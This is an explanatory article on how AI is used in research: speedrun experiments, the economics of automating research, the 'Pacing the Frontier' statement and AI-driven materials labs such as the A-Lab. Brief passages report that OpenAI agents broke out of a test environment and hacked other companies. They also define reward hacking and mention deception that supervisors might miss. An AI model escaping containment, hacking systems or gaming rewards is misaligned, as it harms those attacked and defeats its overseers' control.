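# AI in research and development: why people want it, how it trains AI systems, and what incentives it creates

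## Research tasks and the ways a system learns from them

Scientists and engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for new materials, speed up algorithms, improve the chips that AI runs on and run experiments on AI itself. Much of this work relies on large language models, programs that write text and code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A research agent is a language model that is given tools and works over many steps, planning, writing code, running experiments and reporting results.

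Research of this kind produces results for people to use, and it can also produce training material. A system proposes something, an experiment or a program scores the proposal, and developers may then use the score to change the system. The statement that AI "learns from research" can refer to four different processes, only one of which changes the model that made the proposals.

### A small example

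One possible research task for a language model is to make another model train faster. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest with this goal. Entrants compete to train a GPT-2 model, a small language model whose design OpenAI published in 2019, in the shortest time. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the runs are quick by design.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the contest into a task for AI by giving a language model the existing training program and asking for improvements. A common proposal was to average successive copies of the small model during training instead of using only the last one. A language model wrote the code for each proposal, eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) ran it for 25 minutes, and a program measured how well the resulting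 small model predicted unfamiliar text.

A starting point, tools, limits and a way to score the outcome together make up what researchers call an environment. The grader, which does the scoring, is a program here, but it can also be an instrument, another model or a human expert. The score it produces is called the reward. The chip maker NVIDIA calls the grader a "verifier" in its documentation and describes the reward as typically between 0 and 1. In the speedrun environment, the reward rises as the small model's prediction errors fall, and a proposal whose code crashes receives a reward of zero.

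What a model does with a given input depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and training means adjusting those numbers. Pretraining comes first. The model works through a huge body of text and predicts each next piece, while a training program nudges the weights so that the text that actually followed becomes more likely. Fine-tuning continues from there with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and the training program shifts the weights so that attempts like the highly rewarded ones become more likely. (Many researchers call this fine-tuning too, because it usually starts from a pretrained model.)

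The speedrun involves two models. Every run pretrains the small one from scratch. The larger one proposes the changes, and its weights can stay the same through thousands of runs. Whether they change depends on what the developers do with the rewards.

### Four things that can follow

The four processes differ in what has changed once the work is over:

- *Fitting to data*: a specialised model now captures a pattern in scientific measurements.
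- *Search with a fixed model*: the list of candidate solutions is better, and the proposing model is the same as before.
- *Training on scores*: the proposing model's own weights are different.
- *Reuse of a discovery*: developers have built a result of the research into the next system, although the model that found it learned nothing.

In the speedrun, fitting to data would mean collecting the records of a few thousand runs and training a small model to predict the final error from the settings. That model could do nothing else. The sciences have many specialised models like it. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's post about the first year of its AI search system of the same name, mentions DeepConsensus, which corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and the machine-learned force fields that the software company Schrödinger uses to screen candidate molecules. The system, which uses language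 models to propose changes to programs, improved both. Its changes to DeepConsensus reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. A single project can therefore combine a language model that searches with a specialised model fitted to measurements, and "the AI learned" may be true of only one of them.

Si and colleagues ran a search with a fixed model on the speedrun. In every round the language model made 80 proposals. Some prompts contained earlier ideas that had beaten the starting program, with a request to combine their strengths. Other prompts contained a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something new. Within ten rounds the best proposal, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, brought the small model to the contest's target error in 19.7 minutes, against 35.9 minutes for the starting program. (The best human entry, as of December 2025, needed about two.)

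This is evolutionary search, the repeated proposing, scoring and varying of candidates. Claude's weights stayed the same throughout, and only the material in its prompt improved. Even so, in a comparison that used GPT-5, the search clearly beat generating the same number of ideas without feedback. But Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, liken such a model to a student who can never absorb the ideas behind an assignment, no matter how many times they attempt it. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) similarly says that feedback affects which solutions survive for further work but does not change the model.

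Some systems are harder to classify because they accumulate more than a list of candidates. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a model with fixed weights and an external memory that grows out of the scored attempts. The whole system can improve with experience, but deleting the memory leaves the original model, so it still belongs with search. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also classifies frozen models that rewrite the code around them as search, and argues that systems with fixed weights have to rediscover design knowledge for every task. A memory that developers carried over from one task to the next would weaken that argument.

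Si and colleagues used the same speedrun task to train Qwen3-30B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the scores its proposals earned. In each round, the model made 128 proposals. The researchers ran them all and used reinforcement learning to update the model's weights based on the rewards. Over 68 rounds the average proposal got better, but the best proposal in each round did not.

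Developers can also keep the proposals that worked and fine-tune a model on them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with this one, among others. This is also training on scores, because the scores determine which examples enter the training set.

Researchers can update a model's weights to solve a single problem or to teach it a lasting skill. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open model from OpenAI on one problem at a time, with 50 updates and 512 attempts per update. They wanted a single record-breaking solution, such as a faster program for a GPU, and the model did not have to be good at anything else afterwards. Lin and colleagues wanted a skill that lasts, so they trained on 40 tasks and tested on 10 tasks kept out of training to see whether the learning carried over.

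Developers may also train only part of a system. *Evolving in Thought Space* describes a method that updates only a compact model, which suggests high-level changes. A separate frozen model turns those suggestions into complete solutions.

In the speedrun, a company would reuse the discovery by copying the tricks from the 19.7-minute program into the training of its next commercial model. That model would cost less to train, but it would learn nothing from the search itself, and the tricks would not improve the copy of Claude that found them.

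In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how a system running on Google's Gemini models found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, an operation that takes up much of the work of training. The routine ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Google DeepMind points out in the accompanying announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the models underlying the system are among those that now train faster. Gemini models proposed the code, engineers put it into production, and later training runs took less time. Novikov and colleagues mention training the next generation of models on AlphaEvolve's results only as a natural next step. They call the gains so far moderate and estimate that it takes months for a discovery to lead to an improved next version.

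### What a score costs

Whether developers can train a model on a research task depends heavily on how much time and computing it takes to score an attempt. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost at once. Novikov and colleagues write that scoring a candidate for one of AlphaEvolve's tasks may take only seconds on a single device, but that even 100 hours of computing per candidate is practical because the search needs only thousands of candidates. A speedrun attempt takes 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or a little over three GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues report about 45 GPU-hours for training a model of 486 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

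Lin and colleagues calculate that a typical reinforcement-learning run would need 25,600 scored proposals, and that at 45 GPU-hours each, the scoring alone would cost over $16 million. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also made 25,600 attempts in each of their runs, but their graders only had to execute a piece of code. Apart from grading, generating the attempts and updating the weights cost around $500 per run. Search can work with far fewer scores. The speedrun result took only ten rounds of 80 proposals, which is one reason to expect people to use search before training where experiments are expensive.

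Outside computing, grading a result often requires laboratory work. Someone has to make the material or grow the cells and then measure them, which may take weeks for a single score. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic grader, so Novikov and colleagues place tasks that require manual experiments outside its scope. They add that in the natural sciences people can simulate or automate only some experiments.

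Other research needs expert judgement, because no instrument can tell whether a question was worth asking or whether an explanation is the right one. Experts are slow, expensive and prone to disagree. Developers sometimes have a language model score the work against a written list of criteria. Even programming, which has plenty of automatic tests, has this problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that many solutions may pass the tests while some of them make better design choices. Si and colleagues rewarded only effectiveness and left novelty and interest, which they regard as more subjective, to future work.

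Fast, automatic scoring also has drawbacks. A 25-minute run shows how a change affects a very small model, and Si and colleagues warn that their best ideas may not carry over to larger models or other data. Automatic graders also leave room for reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Even with a good grader, a task is useless for reinforcement learning while the model always fails or always succeeds at it, because every attempt gets the same score and there are no differences to learn from. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time.

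### Using a system and training it

The speedrun has served several purposes. Zhao and colleagues turned it into a benchmark of 19 tasks that measures how well research agents can reproduce known improvements. Si and colleagues used it for search and for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain list it among the environments for which the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties. So we can't tell whether a model changed just from knowing that it worked on the speedrun.

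Commercial environments raise the same difficulty. Developers can use each one for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to collect successful attempts for fine-tuning. Barber and Denain found that the companies that build environments do not always know how a customer uses them, but one startup employee estimated that demand for reinforcement learning was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking. If that is typical, a laboratory that buys research environments probably trains on them.

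A chemist's or an engineer's use of a finished model isn't evidence that the model is learning from the work. The developer might store records of the work and train on them later, but an outside observer can't tell this from the use alone. Evidence of training has to come from another source, such as a published method or a developer's statement that scores or records were used in a weight update. Each reported case of AI learning from research therefore needs to be identified as one of the four processes, and the proposing model's work on a research problem is not by itself a reason to assume that its weights changed.

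## Why companies, scientists and governments want AI to do research

The economic argument for automating research starts from a shortage of researchers. Over the past century, each improvement in technology has tended to take more work than the one before. Countries have sustained progress by paying for more researchers, but the supply of people is limited. AI could do some of the research.

### More researchers for the same progress

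Economists who study growth use an idea production function, an equation that links the growth of knowledge to the research that goes into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, discuss this version:

growth rate of A = (α × A^−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (roughly, the number of scientists) and α is a constant. The part in brackets is research productivity, the amount of growth that each scientist produces. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of scientists could keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, as most growth models of the time assumed. With β above zero, research productivity falls as A rises, so steady growth requires an ever larger S.

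Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing research effort with results in several fields. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for most crops and medical treatments they studied, and in more than 85% of the US companies they sampled. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years on average, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Bloom told Stanford GSB (2017), Stanford's business school, that the United States has roughly maintained its growth only because it could "throw more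 and more scientists at it".

The figures for the whole economy are rough. Bloom and colleagues infer research output from the growth in production that extra labour and equipment do not explain, which can change for reasons other than new ideas. Their measure of research spending includes the creation of music, books and films. They also note that established companies may have moved towards defensive research, which protects a market position and would lower measured productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Among the narrower cases, one measure for cotton improved, and cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. Still, most of the measures for chips, crops and companies fell, and they differ enough that a flaw in any one of them can't explain the whole decline.

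A field in which research productivity is falling can still be a good place to invest. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to grow by only 0.2% a year for each 1% a year by which chips improve (β = 0.2), but by more than 3% a year for each 1% of annual growth in the whole economy (β > 3). Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers, which they did because demand for computing made the gains worth the cost.

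### Copyable researchers

Educating a scientist takes twenty years or more, and a country's population limits how many scientists it can have. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described an AI that would remove these limits, which he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems, as long as it could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

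Training such a system would be expensive, but its owner could then copy it and pay only for the computing each copy used. Karnofsky points out that some copies could be temporary and that copies could run at different speeds. In the idea production function, S would then depend on how many computers people could build and how efficiently the system used them.

Karnofsky describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more and better AI systems, which produce more ideas. He argues that existing computers do not start this loop because they can do only some of the steps, and the human population that does the rest grows slowly.

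Karnofsky also sketches how developers might train PASTA. In the crudest version, human judges would watch an AI read papers and design experiments, and would rate how much each step advanced science. He calls this wildly impractical. He expects developers to train separate systems for roles such as writing papers or criticising designs, and others to act as judges and managers. Much of the training would rely on scores, with AI graders replacing slow human ones. He warns that systems trained this way might develop objectives of their own.

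In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which machines do all the research and people still produce ordinary goods. Better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and the machines improve technology further. Growth speeds up so much that income becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as showing that nothing in the model stops the acceleration.

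The result holds only if ideas get harder to find slowly enough, which in the equation above means that β must be below 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips is well below 1, but their estimate for the whole economy is far above it. An explosive loop is therefore easier to defend for a field like chip design than for technology in general, and even in chip design it requires machines to do all of the research.

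### The work that stays slow

Suppose that a research project takes 100 working days, and that AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project now takes 28 days and the whole is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.8, the gain cannot exceed 5 however fast the AI becomes, because the 20 days of slow work remain. Those days also make up more than 70% of the shortened project. Doubling the AI's speed again would save four more days, while halving the slow part would save ten.

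Aghion and colleagues build the same idea into their model of growth. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when one part of an economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and the parts that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, as has happened with farming and services. In research, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the kinds of work are complements, so a laboratory with unlimited data analysis and one person to run the experiments is limited by how many that person can run.

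When research tasks are complements, automating some of them once gives a one-off gain but, in the case Aghion and colleagues consider most natural, does not change the long-run growth rate. Growth is permanently faster if automation keeps advancing, for example by taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, because the same number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. This case falls between a one-off gain and explosive growth, and it may be the most relevant one for the next few decades.

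Computing has followed the pattern so far. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors in a desktop computer than they had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI could quite possibly speed up growth, but expects these "weak links" to slow the acceleration. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable after 2100. Many AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years, and Coey attributes the gap largely to how much weight each side gives to bottlenecks. Jones also co-wrote the work with Bloom and the work with Aghion, so the agreement between these works on this point is not independent confirmation.

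Software development offers a more independent test. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They studied autocomplete tools that suggest code as a person types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

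The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) by 65%, and software releases by 20%. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. With all three kinds of tool together, commits (the bundles of changes that developers save) rose by 180%.

This 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases that people often compare it with do not cover the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30%. In the 100-day project, one would expect a 30% gain if AI had sped up about 40 of the days by 140%.

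Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort at 0.25, far into the range of complements. In their model, when the output of one stage rises by a factor x, the output of the next stage rises by

[θ × x^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight of the earlier stage. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. With a weight of 0.8 and a tenfold increase, as in the example, the next stage gains a factor of only 1.7, and unlimited output from the earlier stage would add almost nothing to that. The simple calculation gives 3.6 because it lets people move on to the slow work as soon as the fast work is done. The model keeps the human effort at later stages fixed. How much an organisation gains from AI therefore depends partly on whether it moves its staff, and Demirer recommends, in Eastwood's account, that companies shift people towards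 merging, releasing and maintaining software.

Another bottleneck may come after release. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise during the first three months. The apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that in science, even a vast number of AI researchers would not remove the barriers to putting ideas into practice.

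The study is a limited guide to research. It measures software quality only indirectly and leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. The slow stages may also differ in research. In the speedrun, a model that wrote proposals faster would help only if the laboratory also had more GPUs to test them on or could choose better proposals to test. Where the slow stage is growing cells or heating a sample, the laboratory would need more equipment, and some waiting would remain.

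### Different reasons for wanting it

A factor of 3.6 would still be worth a great deal to a company, and a factor of 1.3 might be too if its competitors did not have it. An AI laboratory has a particular reason to automate its own research, because a better AI system is both a better product and a better tool for making the next one. AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%, but Gemini is very expensive to train.

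Competition makes it harder to forgo such gains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two companies might both prefer developing AI slowly to racing. But each does better by racing, because it gets ahead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with the outcome they like less. On this account, a laboratory might automate its research even if its leaders would prefer that nobody did.

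Scientists have more modest reasons. Aghion and colleagues list parts of their own work that technology has already taken over or made easier, including typing papers, finding sources, ordering supplies, analysing data and solving equations. They also mention sequencing genomes and testing chemical reactions in other fields. A chemist who no longer has to clean up data benefits even if the laboratory publishes no more papers, and this doesn't require anything like PASTA. The chemist may spend the time saved on choosing questions and interpreting results, which are the hardest parts of the work to automate.

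Governments want national growth, security and an advantage over other countries. In the United States, President Trump started the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order describes a race for global dominance in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform that combines the government's scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

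The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. Within 240 days, the department had to review the robotic laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The order provides no money, and much of the work depends on funding from Congress.

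According to Scientific American, a central goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has spoken of cutting the time discoveries take from years to days or even hours. If "productivity" here means what Bloom and colleagues measure, AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be, because at a halving every 13 years, research productivity would fall by about 40% in ten years without AI. That is close to the gain in the 100-day example, which required a tenfold speed-up of 80% of all the work. The attention to robotic laboratories therefore makes sense, since AI agents that only analyse data would leave experiments as slow as before.

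Some people want to automate research to make AI safer. Copies of a capable AI could in principle do much of the research into what a model has learned, or whether its supervisors would notice if it deceived them. If AI speeds up research that makes models more capable while only people study how to control them, research on control will fall behind. Using AI for both might prevent this.

Safety research is difficult to automate because no quick test can establish that a powerful model is safe. Experts would have to check much of the AI's safety work by hand, so safety research might speed up less than capability research even with the same tools. Developers would also be relying on the AI's honesty while using it to find out whether AI systems are honest. Automation seems more promising for safety research whose results people can check independently, such as finding inputs that make a model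 misbehave.

### An option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives signed it too, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

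The statement's signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need more time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but competition puts every company and country under pressure. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They want the ability to slow down if necessary, but do not ask for an immediate halt.

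This request follows from the prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and may not slow the field much, but an agreement that everyone can verify removes the reward for racing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to adapt. Axios reports that he said this after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

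Critics suspect the signatories of seeking rules that would keep out competitors, or of advertising how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. His word is some evidence about the people he knows, but much weaker evidence about the companies, which can have commercial reasons for endorsing a statement that their employees signed in good faith. The signatories' motives also do not determine whether automated research would advance too fast for people to oversee.

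The evidence on bottlenecks is more relevant to that question. If reviewing results and running experiments continue to hold up research, capabilities will advance more slowly than expected from the number of AI researchers, and there will be more time to respond. But Demirer and colleagues measured developers whose work still passed through human review, and a laboratory that automated the review as well would remove that bottleneck. The signatories write that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. Their request makes sense given that uncertainty, because governments would need time to negotiate and build an international verification system.

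The signatories do not say what pacing would involve in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets it as influencing when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, in one country or internationally. Someone would have to choose that level and find a way to measure it. The US government would also have to reconcile the request with the Genesis Mission, which it launched to speed up AI development and the use of AI in research.

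## Finding and making new materials

Batteries, magnets and solar cells depend on inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms sit in a repeating pattern. The main catalogue of these crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, has about 200,000 entries, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The database grows slowly because somebody has to make each new compound and work out its structure. Getting from the idea for a material to a finished product takes more than ten years, according to *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026).

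The search for a new crystal usually starts on a computer. A program proposes an arrangement of atoms, a fast model estimates its energy, and a slower quantum-mechanical simulation checks the most promising candidates. A laboratory then tries to make the compound, measures the product, and uses the result to decide what to try next. AI can help at each of these steps, but most of the models are small and specialised, and they don't all learn from the same kind of data.

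### Energy above the convex hull

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into something else. To test this, chemists plot the energy of every known compound of the same elements against its composition and join the lowest points with straight lines, which form the convex hull. At any composition, the hull gives the energy of the most stable mix of competing substances, and a compound's energy above the hull is how much more energy per atom it has than that mix.

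Take two elements, X and Y, and count the energy of each pure element as zero. Suppose that the only known compound, XY, has an energy of −0.80 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and that somebody proposes a new one, X₃Y, with a calculated energy of −0.35 eV per atom. X₃Y is more stable than separate lumps of X and Y. But its four atoms could also split into one unit of XY and two atoms of X. Half of the atoms would then have an energy of −0.80 and half an energy of zero, which makes an average of −0.40. So

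energy above the hull = −0.35 − (−0.40) = 0.05 eV per atom

or 50 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). X₃Y would release energy by falling apart. If the calculation had given −0.45 instead, X₃Y would lie below the old hull and become a new corner of it, and later candidates would have to compete with X₃Y as well.

A compound above the hull can still exist. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite but lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. A compound on the hull may also be impossible to make in practice, since the hull normally describes materials at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make them.

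The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that reduces computation by working with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. DFT is unreliable for some elements. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, give the example of LaMnO₃, which DFT places 120 meV above the hull although chemists have often made it. When DFT overestimates a compound's energy like this, it also makes competing compounds look more stable than they are. When Szymanski and colleagues tried to make one of these competitors, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every attempt produced LaMnO₃ instead.

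### Predicting crystals by the million

DFT is too slow to run on every arrangement of atoms a program can propose. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which used a neural network to filter these candidates. The network represents a crystal as a set of atoms with links between neighbours. It learned from existing DFT results to predict the energy of a new structure almost instantly.

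GNoME improved the filter through active learning, in which a model helps choose the data it will train on next. In each round, the network selected candidates it predicted would be stable, and the researchers calculated their energies with DFT and added the results to the training data. Wrong predictions were useful too, because their results corrected the network where it had been overconfident.

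Khan reports that the search identified 2.2 million crystal structures, of which around 381,000 were predicted to be stable. Leeman and colleagues describe up to 2.2 million crystals as stable. Both descriptions can be correct, because a candidate may be stable relative to the hull of previously known compounds but not once other candidates from the same search are added to the hull.

The part of GNoME that learned is its energy predictor, which was fitted to data from DFT simulations. Because the loop contains only the network and DFT, it cannot detect when DFT is wrong about a compound like LaMnO₃, however many rounds it runs.

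Microsoft's MatterGen (2025) starts from the property a user wants and tries to generate a crystal that has it. It is a diffusion model, a kind best known for generating images, and it begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible crystal remains. The generator was trained on computed structures, roughly 608,000 stable ones according to Khan, who writes that a user can ask for a particular stiffness, magnetic density or band gap (which affects how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light). MatterGen's crystals were reportedly more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generators. This approach helps most when the desired crystal is not on any list of candidates, because a filter can only choose from the list it is given.

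Both systems moved the bottleneck to the laboratory. *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of structures that AI has identified as stable with the several hundred that laboratories had made. Khan also concludes that plausible compounds are now easy to propose but still hard to make.

### How a laboratory picks its next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and a program decides which one to run next. Many of these programs use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untried recipe, the model gives a predicted value, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The uncertainty is small for recipes similar to those the laboratory has tried and large for very different ones.

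A program that always chose the highest prediction might spend the whole budget on small variations of the first decent recipe. One that always chose the highest uncertainty would learn a lot about bad recipes. A common compromise is to calculate the expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

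Here b is the best result so far, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the probability that the recipe beats b.

Suppose the brightest sample so far scored 80. A recipe similar to it has a predicted score of 81 with an uncertainty of 2, and a very different recipe has a predicted score of 75 with an uncertainty of 10. The similar recipe has a 69% chance of setting a new record, but probably a small one, so its expected improvement is only 1.4. The different recipe has a 31% chance but an expected improvement of 2.0, so the program runs that one. If the result is poor, the uncertainty about recipes like it falls, and the program is likely to try the similar recipe next.

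PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, uses a similar loop to make nanoplatelets, flat crystals a few billionths of a metre thick that emit light. The team published its results in May 2026. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the researchers choose the ingredients and the goal, which in this case was to find the brightest nanoplatelets without lead or other heavy metals. The system varies the amounts, temperature and reaction time. Each recipe reacts inside a droplet that flows through a tube, an instrument measures the product, and the program adjusts the next recipe. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours.

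NC State says that the brightness improved and calls the product the best in its class, but it gives no figure for the gain and does not name the formula used to choose experiments. Milad Abolhasani, who leads the group, says in NC State's *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026) that his team ranks possible experiments and selects the one with the highest probability of finding the material it wants. Taken literally, this would mean choosing the similar recipe in the example, with its 69% chance. But he was speaking informally, and ignoring the size of the gain would be odd in a search through billions of recipes.

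The part of PoLARIS that learns is the experiment chooser, whose statistical model gets better at predicting one family of reactions. The researchers also used the results to study why the best recipes worked. A model like this contains no information about other materials, and the method doesn't need a language model.

Comparisons with other ways of choosing experiments are more informative than the number of experiments. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* describes Clio, a laboratory that used Bayesian optimisation to find fast-charging battery electrolytes six times faster than random search. This gain came from the choice of experiments alone, but random search is a weak baseline because an experienced chemist does not choose recipes at random.

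An optimiser also searches only within the limits people set. To deal with this, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory added an "AI advisor" to the self-driving laboratory Polybot. According to University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, the advisor monitors progress and, when it slows, prompts the researchers to decide whether to change the strategy or redefine the range of recipes. The resulting polymer conducted 150% better than polymers from the previous leading technique. Information flows mostly from the advisor to the researchers, and one of them, Henry Chan, would like a later version to learn from their decisions too.

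### Making powders at the A-Lab

Experiments with powders are harder to automate than experiments with droplets, because a robot has to weigh and mix the powders, heat them for hours, and grind the result before an instrument can measure it. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, was built for this work and became the best-known test of whether a laboratory can make the crystals that computers predict.

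Szymanski and colleagues took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed compounds. They looked for compounds that were on the hull or less than 10 meV above it and had no experimental record in the sources they checked, then removed those that would react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose the ones whose ingredients they could easily get.

For each target, the A-Lab began with up to five recipes from a model trained on 33,343 published procedures. The model looked for known materials similar to the target and copied their ingredients, much as a chemist would, and a second model proposed a baking temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, baked them for four hours and measured the product with X-rays. If the target made up half the sample or less, a program called ARROWS³ designed more recipes.

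ARROWS³ assumes that solid ingredients react two at a time, and it records which pairs react and what they form. In the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the ingredients turned into two other phosphates, and the last step from those to the target would have released only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%. By the end of the run, the record held 88 reactions. When many recipes lead to the same intermediates, the program can rule out up to 80% of the recipes without an experiment.

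The laboratory's own results changed this record and the choice of later recipes. The models that proposed the first recipes had learned from other people's papers before the run began. In the corrected version of the paper, these first recipes produced 30 of the 36 successful targets. ARROWS³ improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. Learning from experiments helped with the difficult cases, but most successes came from reusing published knowledge.

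Seventeen targets failed. In eleven cases, part of the reaction was too slow, and the researchers made two of these compounds by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Three failures were probably errors in the computed energies. Across all the targets, calculated stability showed no clear relation to success. Every target had already passed a strict test based on the hull, so the hull may still be useful for screening, but it doesn't predict which of the compounds that pass will be easy to make.

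The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about one every 70 minutes. At a rate of 36 compounds every 17 days, one such laboratory would need almost 500 years to make 381,000 compounds.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's results

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Two more followed after the researchers intervened manually. Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton University and University College London, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new.

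The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret X-ray measurements. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a sample, chemists use Rietveld refinement, in which they start with a model of the structure, calculate its pattern and adjust the model until the pattern matches the measurement. Different structures can produce nearly identical patterns, so a good match does not prove that the model is correct. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have made a new material must also show that known materials explain the pattern less well.

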